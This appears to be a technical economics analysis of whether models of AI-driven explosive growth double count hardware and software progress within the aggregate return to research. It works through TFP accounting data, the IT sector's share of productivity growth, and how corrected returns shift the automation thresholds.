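*GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, simulates how investment in chips and in hardware and software research leads to automation. Better hardware and algorithms increase the supply of "digital workers", which equals the computing power available for a task divided by the amount needed to replace one person. Output depends on the tasks that people and digital workers perform, on capital, on a fixed factor such as land, and on TFP, which the model holds constant. f_A is therefore zero in the explosion condition, so the value of r_A is irrelevant and no overlap can occur.

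Epoch AI lists GATE's omission of progress outside AI as a limitation. The model can't show how AI would affect general research, so its growth forecasts may be too conservative. Epoch AI left this progress out partly for a mathematical reason. GATE computes the investment plan that maximises people's consumption over time, after discounting the future. If total factor productivity responded to research, many parameter values would produce explosive growth and unlimited consumption, and the model could no longer compare investment plans. Modelling such cases would require further physical limits, for example on energy and raw materials.

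Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, takes a similar approach. His model estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the model's three production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. AI can take over tasks in all three. Labour and TFP follow fixed trends that, without AI, make the world economy grow by about 3% a year. Davidson says he does not model the automation of "generic R&D".

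A trend taken from past TFP growth still includes some progress in chips and software, so the model may count a little of that progress twice. But this error cannot grow with AI research. If the AI sectors contributed 0.2 percentage points to trend TFP growth, the model overstates annual TFP growth by 0.2 points, whether AI doubles research or multiplies it by 1,000. In a model that instead uses an r for general research, such as the 2026 model, the error grows with research effort.

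The older model also somewhat supports the hardware return of 5. Davidson fitted his equation to computing power per dollar instead of transistor counts and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research led to about five doublings. He found about 1.25 doublings for software, but called his estimate of the growth in software spending shaky. Cumulative and yearly spending grow at the same rate on a balanced growth path, so these figures are comparable with r. GATE uses a hardware return of about 5.2.

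Of these models, only the one by Davidson and colleagues combines separate AI sectors with an aggregate return for general research. GATE and the 2023 model avoid the overlap because they leave out the effect of AI on general research. Adding this effect to either model would require a value for r_A, and using the published aggregate return would cause the same double counting.

### Other double counting in studies of research

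Economists who study research and development (R&D) often use "double counting" for a different error, which Mark Schankerman analysed in 1981. Firms' records of labour and capital usually include research staff and laboratory equipment. An economist who also includes R&D as a separate input counts the same people and equipment twice.

Suppose a firm has 90 production workers and 10 researchers, all on the same pay, and hires 10 more researchers. Their discoveries raise sales by 8%. Total staff has grown by 10%, so with a labour share of 0.6, growth accounting attributes 6 percentage points of the growth to labour. That leaves 2% as TFP growth, although the number of people making the product has not changed. Counting only the production workers as labour gives the correct figure of 8%.

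Schankerman's double counting makes the measured return to research too low in this example. It can occur in a study of one firm or in a model with one technology, because it comes from how the economist measures inputs. The overlap in the three-sector model concerns which technology gets credit for an improvement, and would remain even if the economist measured every input perfectly.

Schankerman's problem probably has little effect on the aggregate return of 0.32. US statisticians now count research as investment, so researchers have a measured output of their own. In the example, the new researchers' pay would add about 6% to the firm's output, offsetting the 6% that growth accounting attributes to their labour. TFP growth would then be 8% again.

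Adding public and private research can also cause double counting. If a government pays a company $10 million to develop a new material, the money is public research when we classify it by who pays and private research when we classify it by who does the work. Adding public research classified by who pays to private research classified by who does the work counts the $10 million twice. This overstates the amount of research, but it changes r only if the double-counted part grows faster or slower than the rest.

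Economists can also attribute the same growth to both public and private research. Suppose both kinds of research double over some period, and TFP rises by 20%. A study of private research alone may attribute the whole 20% to it, and a study of public research alone may do the same. A model that used both results would predict a rise of about 40% the next time both double. To avoid this, economists have to estimate the two effects together, so that they add up to the actual growth. The same approach would work for software, hardware and general research, but it requires an estimate of how much TFP growth came from each.

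## Are the hardware and software shares small?

In the 1980s, US computer makers produced less than 3% of private GDP but about a third of the economy's TFP growth, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. Their own TFP grew by nearly 3% a year. With a weight of about 0.03, that added 0.09 percentage points to aggregate TFP growth, which was only about 0.3% a year.

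The assumption that hardware and software contribute little to TFP growth is wrong for information technology (IT) as a whole. Makers of chips, computers, software and communications equipment account for roughly half of US TFP growth since the mid-1970s. The assumption is closer to true over the whole period behind the aggregate return of 0.32, which starts in 1930, because the IT industry barely existed for the first half of it. If we count only AI, the assumption holds for software but is still largely wrong for hardware.

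### How much TFP growth came from IT producers?

*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) gives the most detailed estimates. It divides US private business outside farming into four sectors, which make computers, software, communications equipment and everything else, and treats chips as a fifth sector that supplies the others. It infers each sector's TFP growth from its prices and multiplies it by the sector's Domar weight. It also removes the effects of firms running their equipment harder and of disruption when they install new capital from total TFP growth, because neither has to do with technology.

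The latest official figures come from accounts that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and the BLS compile together for 63 industries. BEA (2026) extends the accounts to 2024. The table shows contributions to TFP growth in percentage points a year.

| Source | Period | Producers included | Contribution | Total TFP growth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrne and colleagues | 1974–1995 | All IT | 0.36 | 0.50 | 72% |
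| | 1995–2004 | All IT | 0.72 | 1.61 | 45% |
| | 2004–2012 | All IT | 0.28 | 0.34 | 82% |
| BEA | 1997–2024 | Computers and electronics | 0.17 | 0.65 | 26% |
| | 1997–2024 | The same, plus three software and data industries | 0.32 | 0.65 | 48% |

IT producers contributed most to TFP growth between 1995 and 2004, but their share of it was smallest then because TFP growth in the rest of the economy also surged. The rest of the economy contributed 0.13 percentage points a year before 1995, 0.90 from 1995 to 2004 and 0.06 afterwards. After 2004, IT producers' share rose to 82% even though their contribution fell by more than half, so a share from a few slow years is a poor guide to the long-run share. Over all 38 years, IT producers contributed 0.43 of the 0.73 percentage points of annual TFP growth, or almost 60%. Chips supplied 23% of TFP growth, computers 20%, software 10% and communications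 equipment 7%. Together, these industries never reached 7% of business output.

Part of the decline after 2004 happened because factories moved abroad. By 2012, the share of US business output that came from making computers, chips and communications equipment had fallen by more than 70% from its peak in 2000. Chips kept improving, but more of the TFP growth from making them now appears in other countries' accounts. This shift reduces the overlap with the aggregate return, because the 0.32 comes from US productivity data.

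In the BEA accounts, computers and electronics made the largest industry contribution, though they produced only about 1.5% of value added. Retail trade came second with 0.10 points. The three software and data industries are computer systems design (0.07), publishing, which includes software (0.05), and data processing and internet publishing (0.03). These categories also include newspapers and consulting, so the 48% is only a rough figure for hardware and software together. The BEA accounts cover the whole economy, including government, and use official prices. Both could make their hardware share lower than Byrne and colleagues' share.

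In *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, Jorgenson (2004) studied the boom and found that TFP growth rose from 0.26% a year in 1989–1995 to 0.71% in 1995–2002. IT production, which made up 3.8% of GDP, accounted for about half of the increase. That half is a share of the increase in TFP growth, so it can't be compared directly with the shares in the table.

### Contributions to labour productivity

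Many of the best-known figures on IT describe labour productivity, or output per hour, which also rises when workers get more equipment. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimate that using IT and producing computers together explain about two-thirds of the one-percentage-point rise in labour productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s. That share includes the effect of using IT, which Solow's method excludes from TFP.

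Byrne and colleagues estimate that IT contributed 0.64 points a year to labour productivity growth from 2004 to 2012, 0.36 from using it and 0.28 from producing it. Subtracting only the production effect from TFP growth of 0.34 leaves the correct contribution of 0.06 for the rest of the economy. Subtracting the full 0.64 would make TFP in the rest of the economy appear to have shrunk by 0.30% a year.

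The use effect is large because computers lose value quickly. Oliner and Sichel calculate that in 1997 a personal computer had to earn 68% of its price in a year: 30% to cover depreciation, 34% to cover the fall in computer prices, and 4% as a net return. A firm would therefore buy a $1,000 computer only if it expected the machine to add about $680 a year to output. Growth accounting credits that $680 to capital.

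Using computers could also raise TFP, for example if the computers let a firm reorganise its work in ways that competitors copy. The producers' contribution would then understate IT's effect on TFP. The evidence for such spillovers is mixed. Issues in Science and Technology reports that across 34 sectors of the US economy, those that added computers fastest did not have faster TFP growth. Byrne and Corrado note that industry data show spillovers from the internet and wireless networks but not from other IT, while many studies of individual firms do find them. Nobody has fully explained why TFP growth outside IT surged during the boom, so some of those 0.90 points may also be due to IT.

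### The dispute over high-tech prices

All these contributions depend on price indexes, and there is good evidence that official indexes miss much of the progress in IT. The clearest case is the microprocessor, the main chip in a personal computer. Until the mid-2000s, Intel cut the list price of a processor as newer ones appeared, so the official index, which follows the price of each model over time, fell quickly. Intel then stopped cutting its list prices, and the index showed almost no change, even though a new model still gave buyers more computing power than last year's model at the same price.

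*Prices of High-Tech Products, Mismeasurement, and Pace of Innovation* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) instead uses a price index that accounts for each processor's performance. This index fell by 42% a year between 2009 and 2013, while the official index fell by 6% a year. For all chips, the paper estimates that prices fell by 29% a year between 2004 and 2015, compared with an official figure of 16%.

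For software, Byrne and Corrado explain, the problem is that BEA relies on the BLS price index for application software, such as office programs. That index has risen since 2006. The BLS also collects prices for systems software, such as operating systems, but has too little data to publish them. Byrne and Corrado infer from the published totals that these prices must have fallen. Their software index falls by 7% a year, while the official one barely moves. They also find that server prices fell by 26% a year between 2004 and 2014, compared with 11% in the official figures.

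In the 2017 estimates, correcting prices hardly changes aggregate TFP growth, but much more of it is attributed to IT producers. The shares in the table are calculated by assuming that the rest of the economy makes up 95% of output.

| Period | TFP growth outside IT, official prices | Corrected prices | IT share of TFP growth, official prices | Corrected prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 0.37% | 0.30% | about 50% | about 60% |
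| 1995–2004 | 1.48% | 1.29% | about 30% | about 45% |
| 2004–2010 | 0.23% | −0.01% | about 55% | about 100% |
| 2010–2015 | 0.29% | −0.06% | about 35% | about 115% |

Over the whole period, the correction raises the IT share from about 40% to about 60%. The last share is above 100% because TFP outside IT fell slightly. The 2013 estimates are close to the corrected ones in this table, partly because they used research indexes for chips and communications equipment.

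It is hard to believe that the rest of the economy made no progress for a decade, and Byrne and colleagues suggest several explanations. Official statistics may also overstate inflation in other industries, so those industries may have done better than the table shows. New technology can take years to raise productivity, and fewer fast-growing young firms may have been entering the market. Some IT progress may also still be missing from the figures. An American company that designs chips and has them made in Taiwan adds a lot of value in the US, but statisticians do not always use chip prices to adjust that value for inflation. Correcting this would raise measured TFP growth, mostly in IT.

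Estimates of the total also differ. Byrne and Corrado calculate that correct prices would add 0.22 points a year to growth in output per hour from 2004 to 2014, but 0.4 to 0.6 points to the contribution of ICT capital. TFP growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 points lower than the official figure, which can happen in a country that imports much of its equipment. If they are right, the price correction also lowers the aggregate return for recent decades. In the 2017 estimates, however, the corrections to output and capital nearly cancel out, so the aggregate return would stay about the same.

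### The share since 1930

The data behind the 0.32 run from 1930 to 2014, but Bell Labs did not build the first transistor until 1947, and Intel did not sell its first general-purpose microprocessor until 1971. A share for only the years since 1974 therefore greatly overstates the importance of IT in those data.

Using the numbers above, we estimate that IT producers contributed about 12% of TFP growth over the longer period. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply TFP growth of 1.65% a year, which adds up to about 140 percentage points over 85 years. IT producers contributed about 17 of those points by 2014, if we extend the 2013 estimates by two years and assume that IT contributed nothing before 1974. The table repeats the calculation for narrower groups of producers.

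| Producers included | Share of TFP growth, 1974–2012 | Share, 1930–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 23% | 5% |
| Chips and computers | 42% | 9% |
| Chips, computers and software | 53% | 11% |
| All IT | 59% | 12% |

These are probably underestimates, because American firms were already making computers and telephone equipment before 1974. The corrected prices in the 2017 estimates would raise the last figure to about 17%. Still, the long-run shares are much closer to what Davidson and colleagues assume than the shares for recent decades are.

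But the 85-year average hides a rise in IT's share of TFP growth from almost nothing in the 1930s to about half by the 2000s. The estimate of β depends on how much TFP growth slowed over the period, so a contribution concentrated at the end can affect the estimate more than its average size suggests. The overlap would also be much larger if the return were re-estimated with data from recent decades alone.

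### AI or all information technology?

Davidson and colleagues could reply that even 12% is too high, because their model has sectors for AI software and AI hardware, while these shares also include payroll programs, telephone exchanges and computers not used for AI.

This defence is strong for software. Search engines, spam filters and advertising systems used machine learning before 2014, but better AI algorithms can't have contributed more than a very small part of the TFP growth since 1930. Most of the software industry's contribution came from other software, such as databases and office programs. The model's software return of 1 covers only AI algorithms, so progress in these other programs belongs with general research and should stay in the residual. The software share to remove from the 0.32 is therefore close to zero. The same reasoning applies to most communications equipment,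 which the model does not treat as AI hardware.

Research on chips can't be divided up by what people later did with them. This weakens any argument that few of the gains from hardware belong to the AI sectors because few of the chips sold before 2014 ran AI. Smaller transistors made personal computers and phones faster, and AI processors later used the same advances. Graphics processors, which now train most AI models, were developed for video games. Jorgenson adds that chips helped lower the cost of cars, aircraft and scientific instruments.

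The hardware return of 5 also comes from chips of all kinds, whatever their use. Suppose a better way of printing circuits made personal computers cheaper in 1995, and AI processors still benefit from it today. If we classify the discovery by its use at the time, it counts as general research. But the estimate of 5 also includes it as hardware progress, so the model counts it twice.

A modeller could avoid this by defining AI hardware narrowly, as the design of AI processors. The hardware share of past TFP growth would then be tiny. But the modeller would need a new estimate of the return to designing AI processors, because the figure of 5 describes the whole chip industry. General research would include most research on making chips, so the model would also have to let general research improve AI directly, which the calibrated version doesn't do.

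The share to remove therefore depends mainly on hardware. Under the model's own definitions, it is about 9% of TFP growth since 1930, or 5% if we leave out computer makers and count only chips. The lower figure is defensible because some of the computer makers' progress came from things that matter less for AI, such as cheaper assembly. Corrected prices would raise both figures.

### What the AI investment boom changes

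Spending on AI has become very large. BMO Economics reported in June 2026 that the six largest US operators of data centres planned more than $800 billion of capital spending for the year. However, buying chips and building data centres is investment, which adds to capital rather than to TFP.

So far, the boom looks mostly like capital deepening. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), labour productivity and TFP moved together just after the pandemic, but labour productivity has since grown faster. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that labour productivity grew by about 2.5% and TFP by 0.07% over the four quarters to the start of 2026. This measure of TFP removes the effect of firms working their staff and machines harder.

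Annual BLS data, which do not make that adjustment, show more TFP growth. *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*, a post on the blog Wichita Liberty, summarises the official figures. Labour productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025, with 0.9 points from more capital per hour, 0.8 from TFP and 0.4 from a more skilled workforce. In 2024, TFP contributed 1.5 of 3.0 points. Total capital input grew by 2.7% in 2025, according to the BLS, much as it had in the previous four years. Data centres are still a small part of the country's capital stock, which includes all its offices, factories and lorries, so even very fast growth in AI equipment has a limited effect on the total.

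This may be only the early stage of a TFP boom. The San Francisco Fed notes that labour productivity also began to outpace TFP in mid-1996, before the gains of the late 1990s were clear in the data. It estimates the chance that the US has entered a period of high productivity growth at 57% when its statistical model uses labour productivity, but at only 21% when the model uses TFP.

The industry data end in 2024 and do not show a rising hardware share. In BEA's accounts, manufacturing, which includes chips and computers, contributed 0.25 percentage points a year to TFP growth from 1997 to 2021 but −0.05 points from 2021 to 2024. The information sector, which includes software publishing and data processing, held steady at about 0.11 points. BEA finds that nine of the 11 industries that use AI most had faster TFP growth than the economy as a whole after 2021, but it doesn't claim that AI was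 the cause. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a few industries produced most of the recent gains in labour productivity, and that AI adoption explains little of the change in which industries contribute.

Official data may be missing much of what AI contributes. Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US national accounts have no separate entry for AI. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that US spending on computing for AI, valued at rental prices, rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. They also estimate that "AI GDP", which is what AI companies produce minus the electricity and labour they use, reached $251 billion in 2025, or less than 1% of US GDP.

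Adjusted for quality, the output AI systems produced for users rose about 39-fold in 2025, far faster than spending, while the computing power behind it rose about threefold. Most of the difference, a factor of about 12, came from AI models that need less computation for the same result, which is called software efficiency in the three-sector model. The threefold rise in computing power came from both more chips and better chips, so only part of it is technological progress.

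The 12-fold gain does not measure TFP growth. Korinek and McKelvey adjust for quality by tracking the price of a given score on standard tests, and a cheaper answer to a test question may be worth little to a business. They calculate that if all the quality gains passed straight into final output, they would have added 2 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They call this an upper limit, and do not believe that errors in measuring AI noticeably distort headline GDP yet. But even a small part of it would be a large share of TFP growth. If one-twentieth of the 4 points were real, AI would have contributed 0.2 points in 2025, compared with official TFP growth of 0.8%.

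The AI sectors' share of research has changed more clearly. Korinek and McKelvey assume, from scattered reports, that about half of AI computing power goes into training models and other research. On that assumption, spending on research computing rose from $18 billion in 2023 to $110 billion in 2025. That is equivalent to about a tenth of US research and development spending, which is roughly $1 trillion a year, and it excludes AI researchers' pay. Extending the data behind the 0.32 to 2026 would add a lot of AI research to the measured effort, but so far very little measured TFP growth that anyone can trace to AI.

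## How much does removing the overlap change?

Removing hardware and AI software from the aggregate data could lower the return to general research by about a third or raise it by about an eighth. The direction depends on how much these fields contribute to TFP growth and how fast their research grows. Neither change much affects how much automation the three-sector model requires for explosive growth, unless AI takes over general research while people still do the research on chips and software.

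### A formula for the residual return

Let g be the growth rate of aggregate TFP and s the share of that growth contributed by the AI sectors. Total research effort grows at rate n, and general research grows at rate m.

1. The AI sectors contribute s·g to TFP growth, which leaves (1 − s)·g for general technology.
2. On a balanced growth path, the aggregate return is therefore g/n, and the residual return is (1 − s)·g/m.
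3. Dividing one by the other gives

residual return = aggregate return × (1 − s) ÷ (m/n)

The residual return is lower than the aggregate return only if m/n is greater than 1 − s. If s is 10%, for example, general research has to grow more than 90% as fast as total research. If it grows more slowly than that, removing the AI sectors raises the return.

An analyst who corrects only the numerator can easily miss this, because that correction always lowers the return. Erdil and colleagues describe a similar effect in studies that attribute part of TFP growth to a better allocation of resources. This leaves less growth for ideas to explain, so the estimate of r falls if the series for research effort stays the same. Removing the overlap requires changing that series too.

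We can calculate m from the AI sectors' share of research, w, and the growth rate of their research, h. Total growth is the weighted average n = w·h + (1 − w)·m, so m = (n − w·h)/(1 − w).

### Three illustrative cases

All three cases use TFP growth of 1.5% a year and research growth of 4.3%, the rates that Bloom and colleagues report for the US, so the aggregate return is 0.35 in each. The other inputs are illustrative, although 7% is close to the historical growth rate of chip research.

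| Case | AI sectors' share of TFP growth | AI sectors' research | Growth of general research | Residual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large share, equal growth | 1/3 | Grows at 4.3%, like the rest | 4.3% | 0.23 |
| Large share, fast AI research | 1/3 | A fifth of the total, grows at 7% | 3.6% | 0.28 |
| Small share, fast AI research | 5% | A fifth of the total, grows at 7% | 3.6% | 0.39 |

If AI research and other research grow at the same rate, removing the overlap lowers the return by a third, because only the numerator, TFP growth, changes. If AI research grows faster than the rest, removing it also lowers the growth of research effort by 16%. This offsets a little over a third of the correction if the AI sectors supply a third of TFP growth. If they supply only 5%, it more than offsets the correction, and the aggregate figure understates the return to general research. With this mix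 of research, the aggregate and general returns are equal when the AI sectors' share of TFP growth, s, is about 16%.

The cases with fast AI research describe a single moment. If a fifth of research grows at 7% a year and the rest at 3.6%, the fast-growing part makes up a third of the total after 20 years. At the same rates, its share 85 years ago would have been less than 2%. To correct an average over many decades, we should therefore compare the start and end of the period.

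Total research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. If the AI sectors' share of it rose from zero to a fifth, general research rose about 18-fold (0.8 × 23), or 4.0% a year. The residual and whole-economy returns are then equal when s, the AI sectors' share of TFP growth, is about 7%. Chips alone supplied about 5% of TFP growth since 1930, which gives a residual return of 0.36. Chips and computers together supplied about 9%, which gives 0.34. The correction is therefore only about 2%, upward if we count chips alone and downward if we also count computers.

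### The slowdown makes the correction larger

The published return of 0.32 is lower than the 0.35 in these cases because it was estimated by treating the slowdown in TFP growth as a sign of diminishing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* avoids the discrepancy by deriving steady TFP growth of about 1.25% from the β behind the 0.32 and research growth of 4%, instead of using the measured rate.

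If we keep the measured rates, removing hardware makes the slowdown steeper, because hardware contributed almost nothing in the 1930s and a lot by the 2000s. We can repeat the published calculation without hardware, again assuming that the AI sectors ended up with a fifth of research.

1. Aggregate TFP growth fell by a factor of 1.8. If hardware supplied a third of it by the 2000s, TFP growth from everything else fell by a factor of 1.8 ÷ (2/3), or 2.7.
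2. General research rose 18-fold, so its research productivity fell about 50-fold (18.4 × 2.7), compared with 41-fold for the whole economy. This is 5.4% a year.
3. With hardware's average share at 9%, general technology grew by about 1.5% a year (0.91 × 1.65%).
4. β is therefore 5.4/1.5, or about 3.6, and the residual return is 0.28.

This is 13% below the aggregate return, whereas the ratio of average growth rates gave a difference of 2%. The 13% correction is right only if diminishing returns caused the slowdown outside hardware. If worse regulation or a less efficient allocation of resources caused it, the 2% correction is more accurate.

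Estimates for individual fields outside IT provide a rough check. Bloom and colleagues studied yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat from 1969 to 2009 and made two estimates for each crop. Seven of the eight give a β between 2.5 and 7.2, and so an r between 0.14 and 0.40. In the eighth, for cotton, research productivity rose, so the method gives no usable r. All the residual returns above fall within this range, but it is too wide to help us choose between them. Yield is also output per acre, which farmers can raise by using more fertiliser, so it isn't in the same units as TFP.

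### How far the automation threshold moves

In the three-sector model, suppose AI performs the same fraction f of tasks in production and in all three kinds of research. With returns of 1 for software and 5 for hardware and a labour share of 0.6, the explosion condition becomes

f × (1 + 1 + 5 + r_A/0.6) > 1

The smallest f that satisfies it is 1/(7 + r_A/0.6). Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report this threshold as 13% in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. The table shows the threshold after applying each case's correction factor to the model's r_A value of 0.32. The last column assumes that AI automates only production and general research.

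| Value of r_A | Equal automation everywhere | Production and general research only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (uncorrected) | 13.3% | 65% |
| 0.21 (large share, equal growth) | 13.6% | 74% |
| 0.25 (large share, fast AI research) | 13.5% | 70% |
| 0.36 (small share, fast AI research) | 13.2% | 62% |
| 0 (general research achieves nothing) | 14.3% | 100% |

With equal automation, the correction hardly matters because general research supplies 0.53 of the condition's total of 7.53. Even if its return were zero, the threshold would rise by only one percentage point. When people do all the research on chips and software, general research supplies about a third of the total, and cutting its return by a third raises the threshold by nine percentage points.

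The correction also changes how effective different kinds of automation look relative to each other. Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. In the condition above, automating hardware research has five times the effect of automating production and about nine times the effect of automating general research. With r_A at 0.21, the ratio to general research rises to about 14.

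Their simulation of an explosion within six years, which assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, does not depend on the correction. Lowering r_A to 0.21 reduces the left side of the condition only from 1.33 to 1.32. The software return could fall to 0.67, or 0.68 with the correction, before this scenario dropped below the threshold.

Below the threshold, more automation raises the long-run growth rate without making growth accelerate forever. If the number of people grows steadily, automating a fraction f of all tasks multiplies output growth by

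(1 − f)/(1 − 7.53 × f)

The numerator accounts for the smaller role of human work, and the denominator for the feedback from AI. Growth doubles when f is about 7.1%, or 7.3% with r_A at 0.21. Davidson and colleagues put this figure at 8%. The correction makes more difference near the threshold. At 10% automation, growth is 3.6 times its original rate without the correction and 3.4 times with it.

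### Restoring the gains from better chips and software

The thresholds in the table come from changing only r_A. The calibrated model assumes that better chips and software raise output only through AI, so subtracting their contribution from general research removes it from the model altogether. A full correction also credits that contribution to chips and software, by giving them positive output weights (τ).

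If all research grows at the same rate n, the two changes cancel.

1. Each technology grows at its own return times n. TFP growth is therefore g = (τ_S·r_S + τ_H·r_H + residual return) × n.
2. Dividing by n gives: aggregate return = τ_S·r_S + τ_H·r_H + residual return.
3. With equal automation and the corrected values, the left side of the general explosion condition is f × [1 + r_S + r_H + (τ_S·r_S + τ_H·r_H + residual return)/0.6].
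4. The expression in round brackets is the aggregate return. The condition is therefore the same as before the correction.

In the case with a large share and equal growth, the term for general research falls from 0.53 to 0.36, while the terms for software and hardware rise by a combined 0.18. The threshold returns to 13.3%.

If AI automates some kinds of research more than others, the full correction changes the left side of the condition by

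[τ_S·r_S × (f_S − f_A) + τ_H·r_H × (f_H − f_A)]/0.6

This is positive if AI automates more of the research on chips and software than of general research. The simple calibration then understates the effect of automation, whereas it overstates the effect if AI automates more of general research. When AI automates only production and general research, the output weights of chips and software don't affect the condition, so the threshold is still 74% after the full correction.

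To gauge how large the understatement could be, suppose hardware accounts for all of the AI sectors' one-third share of TFP growth, and AI automates only hardware research. The threshold falls from 20% to 19.3%, but the effect on ordinary output is more noticeable. In the simple calibration, 1% more hardware research adds nothing to TFP except through AI. With the correct weights it adds about 0.11%, half as much as 1% more general research. A forecast of living standards based on the simple calibration would therefore leave out some of the benefit of automating chip research in the years before an explosion.

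The cancellation is no longer exact if different kinds of research grow at different rates. With a large share and fast AI research, 1% more of every kind of research still raises TFP by 0.32%, made up of 0.25% through general technology and 0.07% through the AI sectors. With a small share, the total is 0.37%, and the threshold is 13.1%. The 0.37% is higher than the aggregate return because much of the past growth in research was in fields that added little to TFP. An equal rise in all research would put more of the extra effort into general research, which has a larger effect on TFP.

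The cancellation also depends on who buys the hardware, because the correct output weight is positive for chips in cars and phones but zero for computers that firms buy as equipment. If firms bought all hardware as equipment, the threshold in the case with a large share and equal growth would stay at 13.6%. The true figure is between 13.3% and 13.6%, because some chips go into both kinds of product.

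### Spillovers between fields

The formula for the residual return assumes that each field's own researchers produced all its progress. Suppose 0.2 of the 1.0 percentage points of growth in general technology came from faster computers that helped scientists. In the case with equal growth, the return to general research alone is then 0.8/4.3 = 0.19 instead of 0.23. The other 0.2 points should be credited to hardware research, in addition to what better computers contribute to TFP directly.

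Ideas also move from general research into chips. If a materials scientist at a university makes a discovery that improves chips, removing all chip progress from the aggregate also removes some gains that came from general research, so the residual return is too low. The general model by Davidson and colleagues includes such direct links between sectors, but the calibrated condition leaves them out. Adding them could change the thresholds. Growth accounting can't measure these links because it records which industry became more productive, not where the idea came from.

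### Tasks that AI can't do

The explosion condition also assumes that 1% more AI work raises effective labour by a fixed percentage, however much AI work there already is. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out bottlenecks.

Bottlenecks change the result much more than any correction for the overlap, because they shrink the effect of additional AI work as AI becomes abundant. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 instead of the 1 that the condition assumes, and that 1% more AI work initially raises effective labour by 0.133%. After AI work has grown tenfold and human work has stayed the same, another 1% of AI work raises effective labour by only about 0.015%. An economy that started at the threshold is then far below it, unless AI has learned to do more tasks.

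*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) studies such bottlenecks within AI research, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, AI can improve by learning to do more research tasks or by doing more work per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. Progress accelerates on its own only if the returns to both exceed 1. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, the remaining human tasks hold research back. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work.

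He estimates a return of 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. The overlap does not affect this result because his model includes neither general research nor hardware research.

### How the overlap compares with other errors

Tadepalli's interval also shows that the overlap is small compared with other uncertainties in the three-sector model. His efficiency return measures roughly the same thing as the model's software return. The alternative counts of chip research gave hardware returns between 2.6 and 7.3. The table changes one return at a time and assumes equal automation everywhere.

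| Change | Range of the automation threshold |
|---|---|
| General return from 0.36 to 0.21 | 13.2% to 13.6% |
| Software return from 2.52 to 0.45 | 11.0% to 14.3% |
| Hardware return from 7.3 to 2.6 | 10.2% to 19.5% |

The uncertainty about software moves the threshold about eight times as far as the overlap does, and the uncertainty about hardware moves it more than 20 times as far. Tadepalli finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress becomes self-sustaining, more than all his other inputs combined.

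All these ranges also assume that returns stay the same however much research there is. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible because extra researchers help only if they can divide up the work and combine the results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests one way to relax this assumption. A growing population of AI researchers could start with the research that is easiest to divide, so each additional researcher would help less than the one before.

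If this kind of crowding halved λ in every field, all three returns would halve. The threshold for equal automation would rise from 13.3% to 23.4%, and correcting r_A by a third would then raise it to 23.9%.

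## Does the aggregate figure overstate returns in the AI sectors?

Whether the aggregate figure of 0.32 overstates returns in the AI sectors depends on the units. It is far too low for the progress of chips and AI software measured in their own units, but about five times too high for what 1% more hardware research adds to economy-wide TFP. Hardware is only a small part of all research, though, so an extra dollar spent on it may well add more to TFP than the average research dollar.

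The table uses the growth rates from the cases above. TFP grows by 1.5% a year, and a third of that growth comes from hardware. Hardware research grows by 7% a year and all research by 4.3%. These rates give an aggregate return of 0.35, slightly above the published 0.32.

| Extra research | Effect if it all goes to hardware | Effect if it is spread over all fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more, measured by the technology it improves | 5% more transistors per chip | 0.35% more TFP |
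| 1% more, measured by economy-wide TFP | 0.07% | 0.35% |
| Spending equal to 1% of the whole research budget, measured by economy-wide TFP | 0.71% if hardware is a tenth of the budget, 0.36% if it is a fifth | 0.35% |

### Transistors and TFP

Doubling TFP means that the same workers and machines produce twice as much of everything, while doubling the number of transistors on a chip gives one product twice as many of one component. In the example, density growth of 35% a year comes with 0.5 percentage points of TFP growth, so 1% more density corresponds to about 0.014% more TFP, and a doubling of density to about 1% more. Doubling TFP through chips alone would take 70 doublings of density, or 140 years at one doubling every two years.

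For some technologies, r has no natural value. Bloom and colleagues report no β for medical research because life expectancy does not grow exponentially; in the US, it has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Erdil and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether a measure, its logarithm or its exponential belongs in the law of motion. If we defined medical technology as e raised to the power of life expectancy in years, it would grow at a continuous rate of 0.18 a year. If we used life expectancy in months, the rate would be 2.16, and r would be 12 times as high for the same discoveries.

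A return of 5 therefore doesn't show that chip research is 16 times as valuable as other research, but it is still the right kind of figure for the feedback between AI and AI research. In the three-sector model, AI work is proportional to software efficiency and to hardware quality, so doubling either one eventually doubles AI work, however little it adds to GDP directly. Using 0.32 for both AI sectors instead of 1 and 5 would raise the threshold for equal automation from 13% to 46%. It would also lower the left side of the explosion condition from 1.33 to 0.41 when software research is fully automated, with 5% automation elsewhere.

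### What hardware research adds to the whole economy

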